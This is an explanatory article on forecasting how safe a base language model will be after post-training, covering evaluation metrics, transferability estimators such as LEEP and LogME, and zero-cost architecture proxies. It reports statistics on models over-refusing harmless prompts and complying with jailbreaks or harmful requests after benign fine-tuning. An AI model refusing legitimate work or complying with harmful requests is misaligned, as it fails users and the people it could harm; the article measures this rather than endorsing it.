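# Predicting a language model's alignability before spending compute on post-training

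## What does it mean to predict a model's alignability?

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then post-train it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. A model's alignability is how safe one can expect it to be after post-training. Predicting alignability means estimating this beforehand, from a measurement that takes far less compute than post-training.

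Suppose a developer has ten pretrained models and enough compute to post-train two. They may differ in size, in training data, or only in the random seed of the training run. The developer could pick the two largest, pick two at random, or score all ten with a measurement that takes little compute and pick the two best. It is hard to learn from experience whether scoring the models works better than the other two methods, because the eight rejected models are never post-trained and so there are no results to compare.

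### From raw text to an assistant

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, its numerical weights, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) documents the whole process for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. The result is a base model. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because both follow questions in its training text.

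Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example conversations, each a request with a good reply, and the model learns to imitate the replies. Preference optimization then works from pairs of replies to one prompt, a better and a worse. A widely used method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, give the loss, averaged over all pairs, as

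−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse replies, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training stage, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far π may move from π_ref. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

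Safety tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is usually part of these stages rather than a separate one. In the mix that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes, safety examples make up 7% of the SFT conversations (150,000 of 2.15 million) and 10% of the preference pairs (26,000 of 270,000).

How much of a developer's compute a good prediction would save depends on whether the developer also pretrains the model. A developer who downloads a free base model spends compute only on post-training. For one who pretrains, the final post-training runs can be a small share of the total. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took 234,475 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour). The final post-training runs of its instruction-following version took 4,169, plus 2,409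 for an earlier SFT stage that it shares with the reasoning version. For the older OLMo 2 models, *mSFT* (2026) puts post-training at only 0.3 to 0.5% of all training operations. Reasoning models need much more RL, and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took 96,561 GPU-hours after the shared stages. These figures leave out development, meaning trials of data, learning rates and reward designs, which used over 91% of the compute in each of Olmo 3's post-training stages. With development included, post-training used about 1.78 million GPU-hours, more than the 1.28 million of the final pretraining runs.

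### A definition with its conditions attached

Alignability can be written as a function of three things:

A(M, R, T) = the average, over seeds s, of T(R(M, s))

M is the base model. The recipe R consists of the data, the algorithms, their settings and the budget. The seed s fixes the random choices within the recipe, such as the order of the examples. The test T consists of the prompts, the way of sampling replies and the judge that labels them. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) similarly treats the result of fine-tuning in general as a random draw from a distribution that the model, the dataset and the algorithm jointly determine.

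The averaging matters in practice because two candidates of similar quality can easily swap ranks if each gets a single post-training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave each of 75 one-billion-parameter base models the same safety post-training under two seeds, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. The post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse (95% interval 11 to 37%), the pretraining data for 49%, and differences between pretraining runs on the same data for the other 32%.

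A model's alignability is defined only relative to a post-training recipe, a budget and a test. Lu and colleagues show why the recipe matters. They trained copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model on 500 million more tokens, using web text for one copy and safety-related text for another. After identical SFT, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and capability. Both then went through the same DPO on general preference data, which lowered refusal by 32.2 points in the web copy and 24.0 points in the safety copy. The two base models are therefore about equally alignable if the recipe ends at SFT, but differ by about eight points on refusal if it continues to DPO.

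The training budget has a similar effect. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) followed runs over successive passes through the data and found that more training could reduce over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, while harmful compliance rose unevenly from one pass to the next. A forecast for the third pass therefore can't be assumed to hold for the twelfth.

The result also depends on the test prompts. Lu and colleagues measured 3.3 points of protection on the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 16.2 points on those in the unsafe half of XSTest. The judge can matter as much as the prompts. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small chat models on multiple-choice questions, and some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many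 of those answers unsafe.

Two related tasks have their own names. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-training potential" for the general-performance counterpart of alignability. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) holds the model fixed and predicts how likely a given fine-tuning dataset is to change its behaviour, for example by making it more deceptive or sycophantic.

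### Level, survival and cost

Even with all the conditions stated, "safety after post-training" covers at least three outcomes, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Predicting alignability usually means predicting how often the finished model will refuse harmful requests or comply with them. It can also mean predicting how much of that safety will remain after a customer fine-tunes the model for some harmless purpose. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of fine-tuning on chat models, using five harmless datasets and three seeds. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests and Gemma-3-12B with 7.3%. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the weights, raised Llama's harmful compliance by at least ten points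 in nine of 15 runs, to between 34 and 59%. Gemma's rose that much in only four of 15 runs, to between 18 and 24%. Llama was therefore the more fragile of the two, although it started out safer. The comparison doesn't show whether this difference comes from the base models or from their makers' different post-training recipes. Results also varied by seed, with runs of the same model on the same dataset differing by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

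Making a model safer can also make it refuse harmless requests or lose capability. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models and found a correlation of −0.032 between them. A sample of 21 is too small to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but individual models show that refusing more harmless prompts doesn't always mean complying with fewer harmful ones. On a benchmark called OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and complied with 0.30% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, so a score that predicts refusals in general would rate it highly even though it did worse than the other two on both measures.

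Lost capability is harder to distinguish from safety, as the single-letter answers show. Chang and colleagues discard incoherent replies before computing a refusal rate, so a developer also needs to know how many replies they discarded.

### What a prediction costs

Predictors differ in how much compute they need. Known facts about the model, such as its number of parameters, need none. Ranking models by size alone is the parameter-count baseline, and any predictor that uses more compute has to beat it to be worth having. Next come a few forward passes, in which the model processes some text and the developer records its internal activations or the probabilities it assigns. Few-shot tests need more compute. Their prompts contain a few worked examples, which let a base model attempt a task before anyone has trained it to follow instructions. A trial run, which is a short piece of the real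 post-training, needs more still. Full post-training needs the most and gives the actual outcome instead of a prediction.

*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a rule of thumb to estimate compute. Training a model with N parameters on T tokens takes about 6NT arithmetic operations, and running it on T tokens takes about 2NT. The table applies this rule to a model with 7 billion parameters. The top rung follows the SFT token counts of Olmo 3, and the sizes on the lower rungs are illustrative.

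| Rung | Example | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Parameter count | None |
| Forward passes | 1,000 texts of 200 tokens | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Few-shot tests | 3,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Trial run | SFT on 20 million tokens | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Full post-training | SFT on 24 billion tokens, then DPO and RL | Over 10²¹ |

On these figures, few-shot tests of all ten candidates use less than a thousandth of the compute of one full post-training run. Even a rather poor predictor would therefore be worth using, provided it does better than chance.

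Luo and colleagues observe that the best possible prediction never gets worse as spending increases on such a ladder, because whatever a developer knows at a small budget is still available at a larger one. But a particular trial run can predict less accurately than the parameter count if it is too short or uses the wrong data.

### What the prediction is for

Ranking candidates, as with the ten models, requires only getting their order right. The Olmo 3 developers did something similar when they chose data for the later part of base training. They compared candidate mixes on base-model benchmarks and again after an SFT run. Between the first and third rounds, the base-model average rose from 49.7 to 50.7, but the average after SFT rose only from 35.2 to 35.3. These scores measure capability, but safety scores could similarly improve in the base model with little change after SFT.

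A go or no-go decision requires more than a ranking. If a developer will release only a model that complies with under 2% of harmful requests, the developer needs to know whether the best of ten candidates will meet that threshold. The score must therefore be converted into a predicted compliance rate, which requires results from earlier models post-trained with the same recipe.

Stopping a pretraining run early could save the most money, but it is also the hardest use, because the developer has to score an unfinished model and guess how the remaining text will change it. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the two copies differed in the last text they were trained on, which was only about 1% of the size of their earlier training data. A score taken just before that text would have been identical for both. The effect almost disappeared when the final text was a few hundredths of a percent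 of the earlier training, so the risk is greatest when a distinctive batch of data is still to come.

### How to judge a predictor

To test a score that takes little compute, researchers calculate it for a set of models, post-train them all, and compare the scores with the outcomes. Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only order matters. Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Pairwise accuracy is the share in the right order, with 50% as chance. Without ties, it equals (1 + Kendall)/2. Weighted Kendall gives some pairs more weight, normally those near the top of the list. Regret is the outcome of the best available model minus the outcome of the model chosen using the score.

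Take five models, A to E, with refusal rates after post-training as the outcome, and two competing scores, P and Q.

| Model | Outcome (%) | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | 84 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| D | 75 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| E | 60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Five models make ten pairs. Score P ranks them B, C, A, D, E, which gets two pairs wrong, A–B and A–C. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 80%, and Kendall correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For Spearman correlation, the ranks of A to E are off by 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 places. The squares sum to 6, so the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of squares)/(n(n² − 1)) gives 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Pearson correlation is 0.82. A developer who post-trains P's top choice, B, gets 90% refusal instead of the 96% that A would have reached, a regret of 6 percentage points. Post-training P's second choice, C, as well would not reduce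 that regret.

Score Q also gets two pairs wrong, C–D and C–E, so it has the same pairwise accuracy, Kendall and Spearman figures as P. Its Pearson correlation is lower, at 0.62, but it ranks A first, so its regret is zero. Weighted Kendall, with each pair weighted by 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the two models' true ranks, is 0.38 for P and 0.76 for Q.

Regret is the measure closest to what matters to someone choosing a model, and they can weigh it against the price of training. But it depends on a single choice, so a useless score can have zero regret by luck on one small set of models. Regret therefore means little until researchers average it over many sets.

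Studies report different measures, and for scores and outcomes that are jointly normal (each bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation between them) there is an exact conversion:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

To see why, let U be the difference between the scores of two randomly drawn models and V the difference between their outcomes, both scaled to unit variance. These differences also have correlation r, so V = rU + √(1 − r²)W, where W is independent of U. The point (U, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. U is positive on one half of the plane, and V is positive on another half, rotated from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The score orders the pair correctly when U and V have the same sign. Their signs differ only in two wedges, which together take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, and the remaining fraction is the formula above. *Bayesian Estimation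 of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces the Kendall form of this relation, (2/π) arcsin(r), to Greiner in 1909.

A correlation of 0.5 thus means 67% pairwise accuracy, 0.7 means 75%, and 0.9 means 86%. A score with r = 0.5, which many fields would consider respectable, misorders one pair in three, compared with one in two for random guessing. Getting 95% of pairs right requires a correlation of about 0.99.

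The conversion also prevents misleading comparisons between different correlation measures. By the formulas in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), a Pearson correlation of 0.7 in normally distributed data corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.68 and a Kendall correlation of 0.49. In such data, a study that reports a Kendall correlation of 0.49 has therefore found as strong a predictor as one that reports a Pearson correlation of 0.7.

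*Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023) proves that the formula holds for all elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and others with far more extreme values. Refusal rates fit less well because good models cluster just below 100%. The conversion is only approximate for these rates, so counting the pairs directly is safer.

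## How do transferability estimators score a pretrained model?

Computer-vision researchers had to choose among pretrained models before language-model developers did. Public libraries offered many image classifiers, most pretrained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Someone with a smaller labelled dataset, such as one of aircraft types, would download one of these models and fine-tune it. No model was best for every dataset, and *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that finding the best one by trial took about a day of computing per model.

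A transferability estimator scores pretrained models so that a developer can compare them without fine-tuning each one. The developer runs each model once over the labelled target dataset, without changing its weights, and uses the outputs to compute a score that should rise with the accuracy the model would reach after fine-tuning.

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The head, usually a single last layer, turns the features into a probability for each class. The target dataset has its own classes, so it needs a new head. Head retraining trains only the new head and keeps the extractor frozen, while full fine-tuning lets every weight change. The theory behind the estimators mostly covers head retraining, but most people who use them want to know about full fine-tuning.

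### Scores built on the model's own classes

Negative conditional entropy (NCE) doesn't use the images at all. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, considered two sets of labels for the same images: z for the source task, which the model learned in pretraining, and y for the target task. Let P(y,z) be the share of images that carry both labels. Then

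NCE = Σ P(y,z) log [ P(y,z) / P(z) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels. NCE is zero when the source label always settles the target label, and negative otherwise. Knowing who is in a photograph nearly settles whether the person is bald, but not whether they are smiling, so a face-recognition model should transfer better to the baldness task.

Tran and colleagues proved that, after head retraining,

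target log-likelihood ≥ source log-likelihood + NCE

where log-likelihood means the average log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The proof builds one particular head, which takes the model's source-class probabilities and converts them to target-class probabilities using the table of P(y|z). The best head must do at least as well as this one. Computing NCE costs almost nothing, since it only requires counting labels. But the result assumes that the same images carry both sets of labels, that the extractor stays frozen, and that the model doesn't overfit. And when several source models are in play, their source log-likelihoods differ too, so NCE alone no longer ranks them.

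A downloaded model rarely comes with source labels for the target images, because nobody has sorted aircraft pictures into ImageNet's classes. The model's own most probable class for each image can stand in for the missing label. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, used all of the model's class probabilities instead. LEEP, the log expected empirical prediction, takes three steps:

1. Run the model over the target images and record θ(xᵢ)_z, the probability it gives to source class z for image xᵢ. These classes may have nothing to do with the image.
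2. For each target label y, add up the probabilities of the images with that label and divide by the number of images n. This gives a joint table P(y,z). Dividing each entry by its column total P(z) gives the conditional table P(y|z).
3. Predict each image's target label by way of the source classes, and average the log of the probability that falls on the correct label:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log [ Σ_z P(yᵢ|z) θ(xᵢ)_z ]

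Suppose four images have labels 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a model has two source classes, A and B. The model assigns the images class-A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and the remaining probability to class B. The class-A probabilities for the two images with label 1 add up to 1.7. Dividing by the four images gives an estimated joint probability of 1.7/4 = 0.425 for label 1 and class A.

| Joint table | Source class A | Source class B |
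|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| Label 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Total | 0.550 | 0.450 |

Dividing each entry by its column total gives the conditional table.

| Conditional table | Source class A | Source class B |
|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 0.773 | 0.167 |
| Label 0 | 0.227 | 0.833 |

For the first image, the probability of the correct label is 0.9 × 0.773 + 0.1 × 0.167 = 0.712. For the other three images, it is 0.652, 0.652 and 0.712. The natural logs of these four probabilities are −0.340, −0.428, −0.428 and −0.340, which average −0.38.

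A model whose outputs had no relation to the labels would score log ½, or −0.69, on these images, and the highest possible score is zero. NCE would give the model in this example a zero, because its most probable classes are A, A, B and B, which match the labels exactly. Its LEEP score is lower because the model spreads its probability across classes.

LEEP needs one forward pass over the data and little arithmetic after that. It can't exceed the log-likelihood of the best retrained head on the same data, as long as the candidate heads include LEEP's own predictor. But LEEP builds its conditional table from the same examples it scores, so, as *PACTran* (2022) points out, it behaves more like training error than like error on new data. If a model confidently put each of the four images in a different source class, every entry in the table would be 0 or 1, and LEEP would be zero, its highest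 possible score, whatever the labels were. The risk of this overfitting grows with the number of source classes and shrinks with the number of examples.

### Scores built on features

Many models have no source classes because their developers pretrained them without labels. Other estimators therefore drop the old head and use the model's features.

The H-score compares how far apart the classes lie with how spread out the features are overall. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, define it as

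H = tr( cov(f)⁻¹ cov(E[f|Y]) )

Here cov(f) is the covariance matrix of the features over all examples, and cov(E[f|Y]) is the covariance matrix after replacing each example's features with the average for its class. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

With a single feature, H is the between-class variance divided by the total variance. If the feature is the four class-A probabilities from the LEEP example, the class averages are 0.85 and 0.25, the between-class variance is 0.09, and the total variance is 0.0925, so H is 0.97 out of a possible 1. With many features, the maximum is one less than the number of classes. The inverse covariance prevents a model from scoring higher by having several copies of the same useful feature.

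Bao and colleagues derive the H-score from the log-loss of the best classifier on those features. The derivation uses an approximation that is accurate when features and labels are only weakly related, even though the score is meant to find features that are strongly related to the labels. The interpretation is also exact only if the layers trained on top are linear. Computing the score takes on the order of nk² operations for n examples and k features.

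When the features outnumber the examples, a linear rule can fit almost any labelling, so the H-score goes to its maximum for good and bad features alike. Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021) demonstrated this in *Newer is not always better*, using synthetic data with 1,000 features, where the H-score was about 75 times too high. They corrected it by shrinkage, which replaces cov(f) with a weighted average of cov(f) and a multiple of the identity matrix, and scales down the between-class matrix to match.

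LogME deals with overfitting in another way. Instead of finding the best linear head, it averages over all possible linear heads. You and colleagues treat each target class as a column y of ones and zeros and assume that y = Fw + noise. F is the n × D matrix of features, the weights w have a normal prior with variance 1/α, and the noise is normal with variance 1/β. The probability of the labels given the features, with w averaged out, is the evidence, or marginal likelihood:

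p(y|F) = ∫ p(w) p(y|F,w) dw

For normal distributions this integral has an exact solution. With A = αI + βFᵀF and m = βA⁻¹Fᵀy,

log p(y|F) = (n/2) log β + (D/2) log α − (n/2) log 2π − (β/2)‖Fm − y‖² − (α/2) mᵀm − ½ log|A|

The term with ‖Fm − y‖² penalizes a poor fit, and the term with mᵀm penalizes a fit that needs large weights. The log-determinant of A, together with the α term, penalizes flexibility, so a model does not score higher merely because it has enough features to fit anything.

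The algorithm then chooses the α and β that make the evidence largest. It starts both at 1 and computes m and γ = Σ βσᵢ/(α + βσᵢ), where the σᵢ are the singular values of FᵀF. γ is roughly the number of directions in feature space that the data determine. The algorithm then sets α to γ/mᵀm and β to (n − γ)/‖Fm − y‖², and repeats these steps, usually no more than three times. LogME is the resulting log evidence divided by n and averaged over the classes. It treats ones and zeros as ordinary numbers with normal noise because the integral has no exact solution for true class labels.

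Fine-tuning a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a dataset of aircraft images took 161,000 seconds, including a hyperparameter search. LogME took 50 seconds, 37 of them for feature extraction. You et al. put the speedup at over 3,000 times. But their searches covered 49 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, so if that holds for this figure, a single run took about 3,300 seconds and LogME was about 65 times faster than one run. For a small language model, the whole search took 100,200 seconds and LogME took 1,157, nearly all of it for feature extraction.

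TransRate estimates the mutual information between features and labels, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In *Frustratingly Easy Transferability Estimation*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021) measure the spread of centred features by their coding rate, R(Z) = ½ log det(I + ZZᵀ/(nε)), where Z has one column for each of the n examples. The coding rate is roughly the number of bits needed to store the features with an error of ε. TransRate is the coding rate of all the features minus the average coding rate within each class, weighted by class size. A model scores well if its features vary a lot overall but little within a class. TransRate works at any layer, so it can also help a developer decide how many layers to keep.

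The Gaussian Bhattacharyya coefficient (GBC) measures how much the classes overlap. In *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability*, Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues (2021) reduce the features to 64 dimensions, fit a normal distribution to each class, and compute the overlap ∫ √(p₁(x)p₂(x)) dx for every pair of classes. GBC is minus the sum of these overlaps. In one dimension, two classes with the same spread overlap by 0.61 if their means are two standard deviations apart, and by 0.14 if they are four standard deviations apart.

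| Estimator | Input besides target labels | Quantity | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | One source label per example | How well source labels determine target labels | The same examples carry both sets of labels |
| LEEP | Source-class probabilities | Log-likelihood of labels predicted through source classes | The model has source classes |
| H-score | Features | Between-class covariance relative to total | Linear layers on top; weak dependence |
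| LogME | Features | Evidence for the labels under a Bayesian linear model | A linear head with normal noise |
| TransRate | Features from any layer | Approximate mutual information with the labels | The new head can use all the information in the features |
| GBC | Features | Overlap between classes | Each class is normally distributed |

These scores are quick to compute once the forward pass is done. Using a single processor and a 100-class image dataset, Pándy and colleagues timed LEEP at 0.2 seconds, the H-score at 6.1, GBC at 7.8 and LogME at 12.

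### The bet on frozen features

All six estimators score the model as downloaded, but full fine-tuning changes its features. Using these scores to predict fine-tuned accuracy therefore assumes that a model with good features before fine-tuning will also perform well after it.

The papers that propose transferability estimators acknowledge that the estimators score features from before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues define transferability by the performance of the fine-tuned extractor, but score the original one because the fine-tuned one doesn't exist before training. GBC has a guaranteed bound on classification error, but Pándy and colleagues note that the guarantee requires a frozen extractor and that full fine-tuning makes such guarantees difficult for any estimator. Kaichao You and colleagues leave the study of features after fine-tuning to future work.

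Scoring a model by its pretrained features is reasonable when fine-tuning is short and makes small updates, because the weights, and therefore the features, stay close to where they started. It is less reasonable when training is longer. Nguyen and colleagues say that fine-tuning a whole network to convergence could in principle make the result independent of the source task.

The LEEP paper tested nine image models by transferring each to CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. LEEP predicted accuracy well when only the heads were retrained, but none of LEEP, NCE and the H-score did when the full models were fine-tuned. The paper suggests that a network's size and architecture affect how well it fine-tunes, and none of the three scores takes these into account.

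The same paper reports correlations above 0.94 between LEEP and accuracy after full fine-tuning, but these are for transferring one model to 200 target tasks. Those tasks had between two and 100 classes. More classes tend to lower both accuracy and LEEP, so part of the correlation probably reflects the number of classes. When every task had five classes and 50 examples per class, the correlation for full fine-tuning dropped to 0.76 for one source model and 0.40 for another. A developer choosing among base models has one target and many models, which is the case that gave the poor result. Even the ranking of the estimators changes with the test set-up, according to later studies including *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) and *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues,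 2026).

### From image classifiers to language models

LogME needs only features and labels, so it applies directly to text classification. You et al. tested it with eight small language models, including RoBERTa and ALBERT, on seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of sentence classification. They took the fine-tuned accuracies from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. LogME ranked the models perfectly on three of the seven tasks, although not every model had results for every task.

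Later papers tested such models more thoroughly. *Evidence > Intuition* (2022) used LogME to choose among encoders, which are language models that produce features for a text instead of continuing it. The correlations were mostly positive, but predictions were noticeably less accurate after full fine-tuning, which the paper attributes to the gap between frozen and fine-tuned features. *TransformerRanker* (2024), a software tool for choosing language models for text classification, reports better results. Averaged over six tasks, the Pearson correlation with fully fine-tuned performance was 0.88 for the H-score and 0.86 for LogME, with weighted Kendall correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. The H-score figure comes from averaging the features over all of a model's layers. Frozen features can therefore help predict a language model's performance after fine-tuning, at least when the task is to sort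 words or sentences into a few classes.

LogME must be adapted for outputs longer than a single label. *Estimating Time Series Foundation Model Transferability via In-Context Learning* (2025), which uses LogME as a baseline for models that forecast time series, computes it separately at each position in the forecast and averages the results. This works because every position has a correct numerical value. Neither LEEP nor LogME can be computed without labelled target examples, a limit that *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) notes in its work on choosing models that combine images and text.

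Much of the work on selecting larger generative models uses other methods. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and *LENSLLM* (2025) predict performance from how a model's loss falls as it is fine-tuned on more data, so they require some fine-tuning first. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the model's features, which it extracts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into interpretable parts.

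### What breaks when the target is safety tuning

Safety tuning departs from the image-classification problem in its outputs, its training signal and its test, and it moves the weights a long way.

In the SFT stage, the target for each prompt is a written reply rather than a class label. Bao and colleagues faced a similar problem with tasks whose output is an image. They grouped the pixel values into 16 colours, computed an H-score at each pixel and averaged the scores. The equivalent for text is to treat each next token as a class label, which is computationally feasible. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 4,096 features, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a million tokens of replies, extracting the features takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, and each round of LogME's updates would add about 3%.

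A token-level LogME would mostly reflect how well the model predicts text in general, because pretraining already shapes a base model's last-layer features so that a linear head can predict the next token from them. That ability tends to improve with size, so the score might add little to the parameter-count baseline. The score would also give every token the same weight, although safety depends on the whole reply. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" differ by about one token, and a reply that opens with a refusal can still go on to give the dangerous instructions.

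A developer could avoid text altogether by labelling prompts as harmful or harmless and computing an H-score or LogME on the prompts' features. This takes little compute and is well defined if there are enough prompts. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 features, the H-score without shrinkage would be at its maximum for nearly any model. Even with enough prompts, the score would show whether a model represents harmfulness, not whether it will refuse. Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal in chat models while harmfulness stayed linearly decodable from the activations. A score based on separating the prompts could easily miss such a change.

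Preference optimization and RL replace labels with comparisons and rewards. When DPO starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69, for every candidate and can't be used to rank them. The developer could instead label each reply in the preference data as better or worse and run LogME on the features of the replies. That would estimate how well the model could learn to judge replies, which is a different skill from writing safe ones. RL has no fixed set of replies to score, because each model writes its own and they change as it learns. Two candidates under the same recipe therefore train on different text.

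Assuming that frozen features predict the result of training is also riskier for full post-training, which has several long stages, than for a short fine-tuning run on a small image dataset. The two copies that Lu and colleagues trained differed in refusal only after DPO. An estimator computed on the SFT data would target the earlier stage, when the copies were still about equal, so it could predict that stage perfectly and still miss the later difference.

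The last mismatch is that transferability estimators predict average accuracy on new examples that resemble the labelled ones, while jailbreak tests use prompts designed to be unlike the requests a model has learned to refuse. Knowing how closely the training data resemble the test may not help much either. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.112, which was not statistically significant, between a fine-tuning dataset's similarity in meaning to a test and the gain on that test.

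An attacker can also try many prompts and needs only one to work. Suppose one model refuses each attempt with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999, independently of the other attempts. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of success against the first model and a 10% chance against the second. Yet the models' average log-probabilities of refusing, the kind of quantity LEEP computes, differ by less than 0.01. A slight change in one image's probabilities could produce a gap that small in the four-image example.

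## How do zero-cost proxies score an untrained network?

Zero-cost proxies score candidate networks before any training, whereas transferability estimators compare models that are already trained. A proxy uses one or two small batches of data, or none at all. These proxies come from neural architecture search, which automates the choice of a network's architecture, meaning its layers, their widths, the operations they perform and the connections between them.

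*Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) describes a search as a loop in which a search strategy picks an architecture from a set of allowed layouts, called the search space, and uses an estimate of its performance to make the next pick. Common search spaces hold between a few thousand and more than 10²⁰ architectures. NAS-Bench-201 is a small search space that researchers often use for testing. Its networks all repeat one building block with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations, such as a convolution or nothing at all, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 networks. All of them have been trained, and their accuracies are public.

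Without such a table, nearly all the compute in an architecture search goes to estimating performance, because the only sure way to learn a network's accuracy is to train it. In the 2017 search that made the field popular, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le trained networks on 800 GPUs for 28 days, according to *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2020). That is about 540,000 GPU-hours, more than twice what pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took, though on older chips. Later methods shared weights between candidate networks, which cut one search to half a day on a single GPU. Zero-cost proxies require no training. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) computed 13 of them on ordinary processors and needed 2.6 seconds per score on average.

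### Scoring random weights

A transferability estimator can distinguish two models that have the same architecture but different pretraining, because it measures features that pretraining shapes. An untrained network has random weights, so its zero-cost score depends on the architecture, the random initialization and, for some proxies, a batch of data. Every candidate gets the same data and the initialization only adds noise, so architecture is the only systematic difference between candidates that the score can reflect.

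Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging scores over several sets of random weights. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021), for example, repeats each measurement with three sets. Mellor and colleagues used ten networks from NAS-Bench-201 to check how much the random weights and the data affect their proxy, NASWOT. The scores varied somewhat over 20 sets of weights, but the better networks still stood out. Changing the batch of images hardly altered the ranking, and even replacing the images with random noise made little difference to the trend.

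### Gradient norm, SNIP and GraSP

The simplest proxy after counting parameters is the gradient norm. The researcher feeds one labelled batch through the untrained network, computes the loss L, and finds its gradient, which is the rate at which L changes with each weight. The score adds up the length of the gradient vector in each layer:

gradient norm = Σ_l ‖∇L_l‖

where ∇L_l is the gradient for the weights of layer l. A small training step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖², so a large gradient means that the first step will achieve a lot. It says little about the thousandth step.

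SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow began as methods of pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller. They prune before training, so they score each weight's importance while the network's weights are still random. *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) turned the three pruning scores into proxies by summing each one over all the weights in a network.

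Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, asked how much the loss would change if one deleted a single weight. Testing every weight separately would take millions of forward passes, so they attach a multiplier c to each weight θ and differentiate the loss with respect to c at c = 1. One forward and one backward pass give the answer for all the weights at once:

SNIP = Σ |θ · ∂L/∂θ|

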